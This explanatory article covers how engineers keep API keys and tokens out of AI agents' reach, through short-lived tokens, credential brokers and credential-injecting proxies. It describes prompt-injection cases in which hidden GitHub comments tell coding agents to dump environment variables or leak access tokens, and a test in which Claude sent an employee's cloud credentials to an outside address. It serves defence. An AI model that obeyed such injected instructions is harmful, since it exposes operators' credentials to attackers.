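# Keeping stored secrets out of what an AI model can read

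## What a secret is, and what an AI agent can read

Secrets are passwords, API keys, access tokens and private keys that open an account or service to whoever can present or use them. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that act on files, programs and outside services. It needs secrets for most useful work, such as pushing code to a private repository, querying a company's database or sending an email. But the model can leak any secret it can read by repeating it in an answer, copying it into a log or sending it to a stranger who has tricked it, so engineers have begun to build systems that let an agent use a secret without reading it.

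METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that an attacker stole one of its API keys in March of that year. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, behind a web dashboard that should have admitted only people who signed in through Google. A fault in the dashboard's code, which was largely written by an AI, silently disabled the sign-in check, and for several days anyone on the internet could open the page. The attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and prompted an agent to reveal the API key it used to pay for its model. The attacker also installed a login key on the server, and over about three weeks used up roughly $600,000 in model credits.

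The model's developer had given METR those credits for free, so there was no bill, which is part of the reason nobody noticed. The key also had no spending limit, and staff were used to very heavy model use and stray error messages about rate limits. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and the investigation found no sign that the attacker had reached anything more sensitive. But the dashboard was open for days and the theft went on for weeks, because a copied key keeps working after the leak is fixed. Keeping the key out of the model's prompt would not have been enough to protect it. With a login on the server, the attacker could presumably have read the key from the disk or from the running program.

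### Secrets and bearer tokens

An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request so that a service can identify which account to charge and what to allow. Most API keys, and most of the access tokens that agents carry, are in effect bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key. The service that received METR's key could not tell from the request itself whether it came from the thief or the owner. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the US standards agency NIST has likewise criticized static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens because they do not establish who is presenting them.

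Some credentials require the holder to prove possession of a private key by signing a message with it. The holder sends only the signature, so an eavesdropper on the network learns nothing reusable. This doesn't help if the agent can open the file that contains the private key. What someone can do with a secret depends on its scope, meaning the actions and resources it covers, and on how long it stays valid.

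### What counts as readable

The model itself sees less than people tend to assume, and the agent around it can reach a good deal more. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of an agent's work as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *f* is the model and *a*ₜ is the action it produces at step *t*. The model's inputs are the user's request *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and a memory *M* that persists across tasks. The formula leaves out the environment, which includes files, databases and outside services, but a single tool call can bring part of it into the inputs. If the agent opens a file, the contents enter *Tr* as an observation, and the model receives them at every step from then on.

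The useful boundary is therefore a wide one. Model-accessible state is everything that the model, or code it runs, can read now or later:

- the context, meaning the text given to the model at a given step, with its instructions, conversation and tool output;
- files within reach of the agent's tools, such as the credentials file that cloud command-line programs keep in a user's home directory;
- environment variables, the named values that an operating system hands to a program when it starts;
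- the output of commands, error messages included;
- logs, conversation histories and memory that a later session may load.

An agent's keys are usually kept in environment variables. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that, on a developer's own machine, the agent's session inherits the model key, the GitHub token and the cloud key from the developer's command line, and that any command the agent launches can read them even if the agent never does. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) adds that these variables gather secrets for many services in one place, and that reading them leaves no trace of file access for a monitor to detect.

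What an agent can read also grows over time. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) follows a key that a user pastes into a chat. The key can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports, most of them systems that engineers built to retain and retrieve text. The authors work for Corvic AI, which sells a vault to prevent this, but the path they trace does not depend on their product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a hostile instruction saved in an agent's memory can persist in a similar way, because it loads again each time the agent starts.

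A sandbox reduces what an agent can read by running its code in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. It helps protect secrets most when they are kept outside it. Anthropic says that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal.

### Why fetching a secret used to be enough

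Ordinary secret management relies on trusting programs. A secret store is a separate service that keeps secrets encrypted and controls access to them. When a program requests a secret, the store checks which program it is and hands over the value. The program then holds the secret in its own memory, and the store can no longer control how it is used. This works fairly well because people wrote and reviewed the program's code in advance. A payroll program that fetches a database password will use it to connect to the database, and no sentence in an employee's record should make it email the password to someone. When conventional software does treat data as commands, programmers consider it a bug and fix it.

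A language model receives its instructions and data in one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart, so there is no such bug to repair. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, the text arrives through a web page, a file or a tool's output. Even if the secret store has correctly checked the program's identity, that check is of little use in predicting what the program will do next, because its behavior now depends partly on what strangers have written.

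Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub and sells security tools, describes what changes when an AI model runs GitHub workflows, the automatic jobs that start when someone reports a problem or proposes a change. GitHub built them for fixed tasks such as running tests. The machine that runs a job may hold repository tokens, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and keys for outside services. When a model controls the job, text written by outsiders can influence which commands run on the machine holding these secrets.

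In computer security, a program that fails this way is called a confused deputy: it has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and that also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy blamed the mixing of two authorities, the user's and the compiler's own, which the compiler could not keep apart when it asked to open a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as the same kind of failure, in which untrusted content uses the authority of the person the agent works for. On this reading, an agent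 can hold a valid credential and still take an action that isn't authorized.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes test results in which attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external test of this kind. But an attacker who can post comments can keep trying, and according to Schneier on Security, nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case.

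Resistance to hostile documents also doesn't help when the instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an innocent-looking prompt to run, which contained a hidden step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had typed the request.

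### One pull request, one hostile comment

Suppose a coding agent's only job is to fix a bug that a user reported on GitHub and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the fix) in one repository. It has to read the issue (the bug report and the comments below it), edit some files, push them and open the request. The last two steps require a GitHub access token. The operator puts the token in an environment variable, where GitHub's command-line tool looks for it. A stranger wrote one of the comments, and part of it is inside markup that GitHub never displays.

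The maintainer who glances at the page sees an ordinary remark. The agent fetches the raw text, which includes a passage disguised as a maintenance notice, with instructions to report the contents of the agent's environment. If the model complies, the agent runs a command that inherits the environment variables, and the token enters the context as tool output. The agent's job requires a way to send information out, so it can then write the token into the pull request description, where anyone may read it. GitHub masks secrets that it recognises, but Microsoft showed in a test that a slight change to the string defeats the match.

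Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, 19 of which targeted the agent's secrets. In one, from July 2026, an apparent bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden text that addressed the project's sorting agent by its role and ordered it to copy out its access token in disguised form.

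The attacks were rare, about one in 3.3 million items. All 43 were in issues and pull requests themselves, not in comments, though comments reach an agent by the same route. Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Stripping the hidden passages first reduced compliance to zero. This precaution is easy and worth taking, but it doesn't protect against hostile text that is visible.

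Clearing a secret's environment variable before each command can easily leave the secret readable by other tools. Anthropic's Claude Code action for GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but Microsoft found that the action's file-reading tool was not covered by that protection and could still read them. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

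### Reading, using, keeping

An attacker in this example may gain three different things, and a defence against one can leave the others untouched.

Reading the secret means its value reaches the attacker, here through the pull request. This does limited harm if the token expires before anyone tries it.

An attacker can use a secret through the agent without either of them reading it. The stranger could use the comment to tell the agent to add a vulnerability to the fix, and the agent would submit the fix with the operator's token, which stays where it is stored. Sixteen of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found worked this way. Several came from one account, which posted bait issues that required any agent taking up the work to star and follow the account first. Kenney and colleagues concede that, even with their vault, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation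 that its access allows.

The METR theft was expensive because the attacker kept the secret for later use elsewhere. An attacker who has the key no longer needs the agent, so switching the agent off doesn't help unless someone also revokes the key. There is a market for such keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and names the targets, and the keys' owners pay for the attack. Biometric Update reports that Google's threat researchers found one server holding more than 23,800 harvested secrets.

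### Three positions

Engineers who accept this still disagree about how far to move the secret from the agent. The smallest change is to let the agent keep a token that works on only one repository and expires soon after the task, which limits what a thief can do with it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists such short-lived credentials among existing defences. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* objects that narrowing a token's scope relies on a guess about what a model can't do with it, and that the guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

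Others take the token out of the sandbox and use a credential-injecting proxy, a trusted component that adds the real secret to a network request after the request has left the agent's environment. The agent sees at most a placeholder that is useless as a credential. Anthropic uses a similar design, in which a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and calls the outside service itself. In the running example, the hostile comment could then no longer make the agent leak a usable secret from its environment, but the agent could still send any request to which the proxy would add the secret.

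In the strictest setup, the agent has no general access to GitHub. A credential broker, a trusted component that holds the secret and controls its use, lets the agent perform only a specific operation, such as opening a pull request in one repository from one branch. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* still describes brokered credentials as an open research direction. Even a broker that checked the repository and branch on every request would allow a pull request containing the stranger's sabotage, unless something or someone also checked the code.

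## Giving the agent a short-lived, narrow credential

With a short-lived, narrow token, the coding agent from the running example would still call GitHub directly. Git, GitHub's command-line tool and the cloud providers' libraries can already send a token, so they don't need rewriting. A proxy adds a second network hop to every call, has to understand the format of every service behind it, and cuts the agent off when it fails. With an issued token, the service itself enforces the limits. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, lists mechanisms for issuing temporary credentials at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub, and calls the approach proven at massive scale. That record comes mostly from conventional programs, though, and an agent, unlike those programs, may follow instructions in a stranger's comment.

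Expiry also protects against leaks that nobody notices. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025. It is a sponsored article by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the code doesn't help, because Git keeps every earlier version. In a GitGuardian test, an AI agent recovered an Amazon key that was deleted one commit after it was added.

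Large companies also forget to replace stolen keys. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, an attacker used secrets stolen from Microsoft's GitHub workflows to publish malicious packages in May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets, and about a month later the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of its repositories. Tokens that expired within an hour would have been useless in the second attack.

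### Issuing a token, step by step

Hartman's document sets out a design for the whole procedure but reports no tests. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, submitted it in March 2026 without the backing of a working group. In late August it was still at its first version, which expired after six months, on 30 September.

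The agent must first prove its identity to the broker. A stored password would be another secret to steal, so the draft uses SPIRE, a program that checks which machine and process is making the request and issues a certificate to that agent session. This is called a workload identity. The certificate names the user and the session, and lasts an hour by default. Microsoft's managed identities serve a similar purpose. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends them wherever a service supports them, because developers then don't have to keep credentials in their code.

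To request a credential, the agent fills in a form that the draft calls a task request envelope. For the pull request, it would specify the service (GitHub), the action (opening a pull request) and the resource (the one repository). It would also include the permissions needed, a lifetime in seconds, a reference to the user's original instruction and a short reason. The agent signs the envelope with its workload identity.

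The broker's policy component, which has no access to any secret, compares the request with written rules and the agent's usual behavior. It can approve, refuse or narrow the request, or pass it to a person. Routine requests go through automatically. For riskier ones, someone gets a notification, and the broker refuses the request if they don't answer within five minutes by default. Destructive or administrative actions also require that person to confirm with a security key or similar device.

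**Exchange.** A second part of the broker accepts only signed approvals. It fetches the long-lived secret from storage, exchanges it for a temporary token and wipes the secret from memory. The general standard for this exchange is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published in 2020. A program sends an authorization server a token it already has, specifies the service and permissions it needs, and receives a new token. The new token can record who is acting for whom, which is useful when one agent delegates work to another.

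On GitHub, the operator registers the agent as a GitHub App, which has an identity separate from any person's account, and installs it on the repository. The broker keeps the App's private key. When the policy component approves a request, the broker signs a short statement with that key and asks GitHub for an installation token limited to this repository and to the permissions for pushing code and opening pull requests. The broker gives the agent only the installation token.

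**Expiry.** The broker keeps a lease for each token, which records how long the token may remain valid. By default, leases can't be renewed, so an agent that needs more time must prove its identity and apply again. Tokens in the draft are meant to last seconds to minutes, and the sample request is for 60 seconds. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, so a broker would have to revoke them early to enforce a shorter lease.

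A thief can't extend a stolen token under these rules. But a hijacked agent can request a new one, and the broker will grant it if the request looks like the agent's normal work. A short lifetime therefore protects much more against an attacker who has only a stolen token than against one who still controls the agent.

### Why the draft prefers issued tokens

Hartman's draft calls this method token minting and compares it with two others. In the first, the proxy gateway, a proxy injects the credential, so the agent never holds the secret. In the second, credential wrapping, the broker gives the agent the actual long-lived key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or the time runs out.

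| | Proxy gateway | Token minting | Credential wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds a real credential | Never | Temporarily | Until revocation |
| Added delay | High, on every call | Low, once per token | None |
| Single point of failure | Yes | No | No |
| Works with any service | Yes | Only if it issues short-lived tokens | Yes |
| Harm from a compromise | Minimal | Limited by the token's lifetime | Full until revocation |
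| Recommended use | Fallback | Primary method | Old services only |

The draft makes token minting the primary method because it avoids most of the proxy's drawbacks while keeping the long-lived key away from the agent. But the entry on single points of failure looks too favorable, because the draft also requires the broker to issue nothing while its policy component, secret storage or audit log is down. With 60-second tokens, an outage in any of these would stop every agent within about a minute.

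The delay seems to be small. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a test broker that exchanged a token in about 5.4 microseconds and checked one in 2.6. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They timed only the broker's own computation, on a laptop. A real exchange with GitHub also requires a network call, but an agent makes that call only once per token.

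Hartman also forbids the policy component to consider the agent's stated reason, because a hijacked agent can write whatever reason is most likely to persuade. The draft keeps the reason only as evidence for later investigations. Hartman claims that no risk remains if implementers follow this rule, but that is true only for automatic approvals. When the broker passes a request to a person, the draft has the approver see the agent's reason next to the requested action, and a plausible lie could still sway them.

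### Tying the token to a key

An issued token is still a bearer token unless something ties it to its owner. One way to do this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues standardized in 2023 as RFC 9449. The agent creates a new key pair and sends the public key with its token request. The issuer records that key's fingerprint in the token. For each call, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request type, address, time and a unique number. The service checks that the signature matches the key recorded in the token and that the statement matches the request.

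This stops anyone who has only the token from using it. If the hostile comment in the running example got the agent to paste a DPoP token into the pull request description, a reader could copy it but couldn't sign a request. An attacker who intercepted a complete request wouldn't gain much either, since its signature isn't valid for any other request and the service can reject a repeat.

The protection fails if the agent leaks the private key along with the token, as Hartman concedes. Dantuluri and Sundi found the equivalent weakness in their broker, which ties tokens to the agent's workload identity. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. They treat this as a stated assumption rather than a flaw, which is reasonable for judging the broker, but an operator still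 has to keep the identity out of the agent's reach. A separate process could hold the key and sign for the agent, although a hijacked agent could ask it to sign harmful requests.

The service also has to support DPoP, but GitHub accepts installation tokens as ordinary bearer tokens. For such services, Hartman puts a proxy in front to check the signature and add the real credential. The agent then no longer calls the service directly, which was what made issued tokens attractive. The draft's security section makes DPoP mandatory, but its list of features for a minimal deployment leaves DPoP out.

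The cloud company Fly.io explains in *Operationalizing Macaroons* that tokens used by running programs usually shouldn't expire, because the programs would stop working. Fly.io can instead lock such a token to one virtual machine, so that a copy is useless anywhere else. An attacker who takes over a physical server gets only the tokens that have been used on it.

### What a thief can do before expiry

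The number of calls a thief can make is the call rate multiplied by the time the token has left:

*N* = *r* × (*T* − *t*)

Here *r* is the number of calls per second, *T* is the token's lifetime and *t* is its age when the thief starts using it. At 10 calls a second, a thief who starts using a token the moment it is issued can make 600 calls if it lasts 60 seconds and 36,000 if it lasts an hour. If the thief starts at a random moment in the token's life, the averages are 300 and 18,000.

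A recent intrusion suggests how fast attackers now work. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. ARTEX is an open-source tool whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks towards a goal the operator sets. It appeared in July 2026 for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it by August, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

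In the fastest case, an agent searched public GitHub, found the secret that an application used to sign in to Microsoft's cloud, and signed in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store. According to Help Net Security, one batch of requests failed because the agent used the wrong version of the interface, but it corrected the mistake without human help and got through about 28 seconds later.

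Infobae cautions that five minutes is a single observed case, not an average. In another intrusion, described in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), a group went from first targeting to privileged access in just under three hours. It is also unclear whether the attacker in the five-minute case used ARTEX, because Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general, without naming ARTEX. The timing matters here whichever tool the attacker used.

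If the agent had found a 60-second token issued when its search began, the token would have expired four minutes before the data theft started. An hour-long token would have had 55 minutes left when the theft began, enough for 33,000 calls at the same rate. But the secret in this case was long-lived and could be used to obtain new tokens, so the intrusion wasn't a direct test of short-lived credentials.

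An attacker may also need much less than five minutes. If a hostile comment makes the agent send its token straight to the attacker's server, the attacker doesn't have to search for anything. If the first attempt fails and the correction takes 28 seconds, as it did in the Key Vault case, a 60-second token would still have 32 seconds left. That is enough time for 320 calls, and a single call can be enough to download a private repository.

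The calculation also assumes that the thief gets only the token. In Hartman's design, the workload identity lasts an hour by default, and a thief who could use it from the start could keep requesting 60-second tokens until it expired. Unless the broker detected something unusual, the limit would be close to 36,000 calls again. An operator should therefore base the window on the longest-lived credential the agent can reach.

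### Coarse scopes, slow revocation and permanent keys

Narrow scopes limit what each of those calls can do. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over an agent working for another agent, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could perform all 8,100 with a shared broad token, but an average of 1.5 with a token limited to the delegated task. This difference follows largely from the setup, since the broad token allowed every action by design and the simulation already specified which actions each task required. In practice, someone has to work out those actions beforehand, which is the guesswork that Anthropic objects to.

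The service may not offer a scope as narrow as the policy. Hartman's sample envelope is a request to post a message in one Slack channel, but the permission it lists is for writing to channels. Unless Slack can issue a token for that channel alone, the agent could post in others, and the calls would not pass through the broker. Similarly, GitHub's installation tokens can be limited to a repository but not to a branch, so the coding agent could push to any branch that the repository's rules don't protect.

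Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports a case from the internet company Cloudflare that shows what a broad token can allow. Attackers obtained a token that covered a whole account and had no rate limit or restriction on where calls could come from. Investigators counted about 400 requests for database dumps within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm whether the requests returned any data.

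Relying on users to narrow their own tokens doesn't seem to work well either. Fly.io uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further without asking the issuer. A user could limit an administrator's token to a single operation before sending it, and the recipient couldn't remove that limit because adding it irreversibly changes the token's signature. *Operationalizing Macaroons* reports that users rarely do this, while Fly.io's own systems do it routinely. A broker that narrows every token before issuing it doesn't depend on users to take that step.

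If someone notices a theft, the operator can revoke the token before it expires, but the services that accept it may continue to do so for a while. Many of them store the results of recent checks to save time. At Fly.io, more than 98% of token checks use a stored result and never reach the central database. The programs that check tokens therefore poll a list of revocations and delete the matching results, and if they lose contact for too long, they delete all stored results. Hartman accepts that services that work this way will always have some delay, and relies mainly on very short token lifetimes.

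Revoking a stolen token helps only if there is time to detect the theft, send the revocation order and propagate it before the token expires. With a 60-second token, there rarely will be. With GitHub's hour-long tokens, revocation is worth trying, and stopping a thief after ten minutes instead of an hour would prevent 30,000 of the 36,000 calls.

Some services issue only long-lived keys. Credential wrapping works with them, but the agent then holds the full key, and if revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely. Revoking the key after every task also breaks any other program that uses it. Each agent would therefore need its own key, and the service would have to let the broker create and delete keys automatically. Hartman discourages wrapping for these reasons and has the broker flag each use of it in the audit log. The draft's preferred fallback for these services is the proxy. The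 agent gets a temporary token that only the proxy accepts, and the proxy adds the real key to the request.

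## Attaching the credential outside the agent's sandbox

Hartman's draft recommends a credential-injecting proxy only as a fallback. Since late 2025, though, Anthropic, OpenAI and several sandbox vendors have built one into their agent products, so that the agent never holds a working credential.

An attacker who takes over such an agent can misuse the GitHub token but can't copy it. Every malicious call has to pass through the proxy while the hijacked session is running, so ending the session ends the attack. This is true however long the token stays valid, unless it leaks by some other route. If METR had kept its API key in a proxy on another machine, the attacker could have spent credits only through the compromised server, and shutting that server down would have stopped the theft.

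A person debugging a new integration may have to see the key, but an agent usually needs only the ability to call the service, as Loganathan (2026) argues in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*. The difference matters more as a company runs more agents, because every package they install and every log line they write could leak a key they can access.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) also objects to giving an agent short-lived tokens. Many services don't support exchanging an identity for such a token, so the operator ends up building and running an exchange service. A proxy works with those services as they are. It can also enforce limits that a service doesn't offer, such as restricting the coding agent to one branch, which GitHub's tokens can't do. Cloudflare and LangChain, the maker of LangSmith, both sell the proxies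 they recommend.

### Anthropic's argument and its two patterns

In April 2026, Anthropic added an argument about model progress when it described Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. In the original design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the credentials could then start new, unrestricted sessions and assign them work.

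Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic regards their scope as a guess about the model's limits, and an earlier guess of this kind had already become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added resets to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets useless. A wrong assumption about a token could do much more harm. For example, permission to push code to one repository looks narrow, but if the build server runs whatever is pushed and has access to deployment keys, a sufficiently capable model could use that permission to reach the keys.

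This is a good reason not to rely on scope alone, but limiting the token's scope is still necessary. The proxy adds the token to any request its rules allow, so a broad token still gives a hijacked agent broad powers.

Anthropic keeps tokens out of the sandbox in two ways, and the coding agent in the running example would use both. The first is for Git. The operator supplies a GitHub token with the repository. When the sandbox starts, the service uses the token to clone the code and wires it into the local Git remote, the saved address for pushing and pulling. According to *Managed Agents*, apparently a republished copy of Anthropic's developer notes, the token stays outside the container, and a proxy adds it to Git traffic after the traffic leaves. Without that detail, wiring the token into the remote could mean storing it in a file the agent can read. The web version of Claude Code already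 used a similar proxy, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). There, Git inside the sandbox signs in to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential and the branch, then attaches the real GitHub token.

To open the pull request, the agent uses a tool connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Anthropic stores the tool's access token in a vault. When Claude calls the tool, a dedicated proxy uses a separate token, which identifies the session, to fetch the matching access token and then calls GitHub. Neither Claude nor the program that runs its loop ever receives the access token.

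Command-line programs that expect a key in an environment variable fit neither pattern. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a way to support them, in which the variable holds a placeholder and the real key is attached at the edge of the network.

Pluto Security (2026), a security firm, explored Managed Agents from inside a sandbox in April. It concluded that vault secrets never enter the sandbox, though it relied partly on Anthropic's description. Its tests confirmed that the agent can read environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt, so any key a developer pastes into those is unprotected. The agent also holds one real credential, a signed token for using the proxy. The proxy rejected the token when it was used from another container, but the token revealed the customer's organization ID and the full list of hosts the agent could reach.

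### One request, from placeholder to response

Suppose the coding agent has finished its fix and opens the pull request with GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes a working setup for this on Google's hosted agents. The tool won't run without a token, so the operator sets the token's environment variable to a dummy value. The tool puts that value in the `Authorization` header, the line of a request that carries the credential, and tries to connect to `api.github.com`.

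The connection uses HTTPS, which encrypts the request so that nothing between the tool and GitHub can read or change it. To add a header, the proxy therefore has to pose as GitHub, so that the tool's encrypted connection ends at the proxy.

A program verifies a website's identity by its certificate, which must be signed by a certificate authority that the program trusts. The operator creates a private authority for the proxy and adds it to the sandbox's trusted list. When the tool connects to `api.github.com`, the proxy produces a certificate for that name, signed by the private authority, and the tool accepts it. The authority's private key must stay outside the sandbox, because anyone who has it could impersonate any site to programs inside. Cloudflare creates a new authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key works only against that sandbox.

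The proxy now decrypts the request and looks up the destination in its rules. If it finds a rule for `api.github.com`, it overwrites the header:

```
leaving the sandbox:  Authorization: Bearer dummy
arriving at GitHub:   Authorization: Bearer <real token>
```

When the agent pushes code to `github.com`, the token must be in a different format, so that host needs its own rule. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection, to the real GitHub, and forwards the request. It must verify GitHub's certificate before forwarding the request, or it could send the token to an impostor. GitHub creates the pull request and replies with its number and address, which the proxy passes back to the agent. Some services repeat the request's headers in their replies, so the secret can occasionally reach the agent this way.

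If the hostile comment gets the agent to copy its environment variables into the pull request description or send them to the attacker's server, the leak exposes the word "dummy" instead of the real token. This assumes the proxy replaces the placeholder only in headers. A proxy that replaced it anywhere in a request would insert the real token into the description and publish it on GitHub, an approved destination. Docker's *Manage credentials* limits replacement to chosen headers and leaves the request body unchanged.

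The proxy also has to receive the traffic. The usual method is to set environment variables that tell programs to use it, but Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns that some programs ignore them, as the built-in `fetch` function of Node.js does by default. Stronger designs block all other routes out of the sandbox. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy*, documentation from a company that sells secret management, describes a sandbox that can't look up internet addresses or connect to them directly, so a program that ignores the settings fails with an error. Pluto Security found that in Anthropic's sandbox, too, lookups failed and direct connections timed out when the proxy settings were removed.

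If a program lets the operator change the address it calls, interception isn't necessary. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which each agent sends its model requests to a local address, where a separate container adds the key and forwards the request. An audit had found the company's keys scattered across shell settings, `.env` files and configuration files that any user could read, and the new design took them out of the agent's container. But most programs that call GitHub or a package registry expect to use the real address.

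### How the products differ

OpenAI also uses a proxy for the containers in which its models run commands, because open internet access makes it harder to prevent leaks of credentials and data (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). OpenAI's *Shell* describes the feature for developers and calls it domain secrets. Deno, which makes a JavaScript runtime, offers a comparable feature in its cloud sandboxes. The table compares these with the three designs from Docker, Cloudflare and LangChain.

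| Design | Where the secret sits | What the agent sees | What triggers injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI domain secrets | In the developer's API call, then in a proxy beside the container | A placeholder name such as `$API_KEY` | A request to the domain approved for that secret |
| Docker Sandboxes | In the keychain of the user's own computer | The text `proxy-managed` | An HTTPS request to a domain listed for the service |
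| Cloudflare Sandboxes | In the settings or storage of a small program outside the sandbox | Nothing | A request to a host for which the developer wrote a handler |
| Deno Sandbox | In Deno's cloud platform | A placeholder in an environment variable | A request to a host listed for that secret |
| LangSmith Auth Proxy | In the customer's workspace settings, or with its own token service | Nothing | A request whose host and path match a rule |

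Docker's design keeps the secret on the user's machine, while the other four require the user to trust a cloud company with it. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in an ordinary file and relies on file permissions to protect them. Fly.io's Tokenizer, a related proxy, receives the encrypted secret with each request.

Some proxies replace a placeholder in the request with the real credential, while others write the authentication header on every request to the right host. The difference in security is small. With the second method, a malicious package in the sandbox gets an authenticated connection automatically, but with the first it only has to read the placeholder from the environment and use it. Placeholders are mainly useful when an agent has several credentials for one service, because they let the program choose which to use.

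Cloudflare's handlers are the most flexible of the five because they are ordinary code. A handler can refuse every request that would change data, or choose a different key for each sandbox. However, the developer has to write the security rules correctly. LangChain's rules are simpler, but they can match a path as well as a host. A rule could therefore limit a GitHub token to paths beginning with `/repos/`, though that would still cover every repository the token can access.

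A proxy can also use short-lived tokens. LangSmith can request a token from the customer's service when it has none stored, and it rejects the agent's request if that service fails. Docker can run a command on the user's computer to fetch the secret, and by default it reuses the result for 55 minutes, slightly less than the lifetime of a GitHub installation token. With either method, the sandbox contains no token to steal, and a token stolen from the proxy soon expires. An operator who can issue short-lived tokens therefore has little reason to give them directly to the agent, except to avoid the extra delay and dependence on the proxy.

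### Tying a secret to its destination

Hiding a secret does little good if the agent can have the proxy send it anywhere. The operator therefore uses destination binding, listing the hosts that may receive each secret so that the proxy adds that secret only to requests for those hosts.

Anthropic's vaults let the operator limit a secret to listed hosts or allow it on any host the sandbox may contact. Pluto Security found that, in April 2026, sandboxes could contact the whole internet by default. If the operator kept that default and allowed the secret on any host, an attacker could use a hostile comment to tell the agent to send the secret's placeholder to the attacker's server. If the agent complied, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key on the way.

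The alternative to a list is to let the model judge where a secret may go. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well models do this. It gave seven models passwords and other personal data for 15 fictional services, such as banks and health portals, with real and fake login pages. Each fake page had one of eight warning signs, including a misspelled domain, a bare numeric address, a certificate warning and an unencrypted connection to the correct host. The benchmark counted a leak only when a model submitted some of the data it had been given, whatever the model said about its own behavior.

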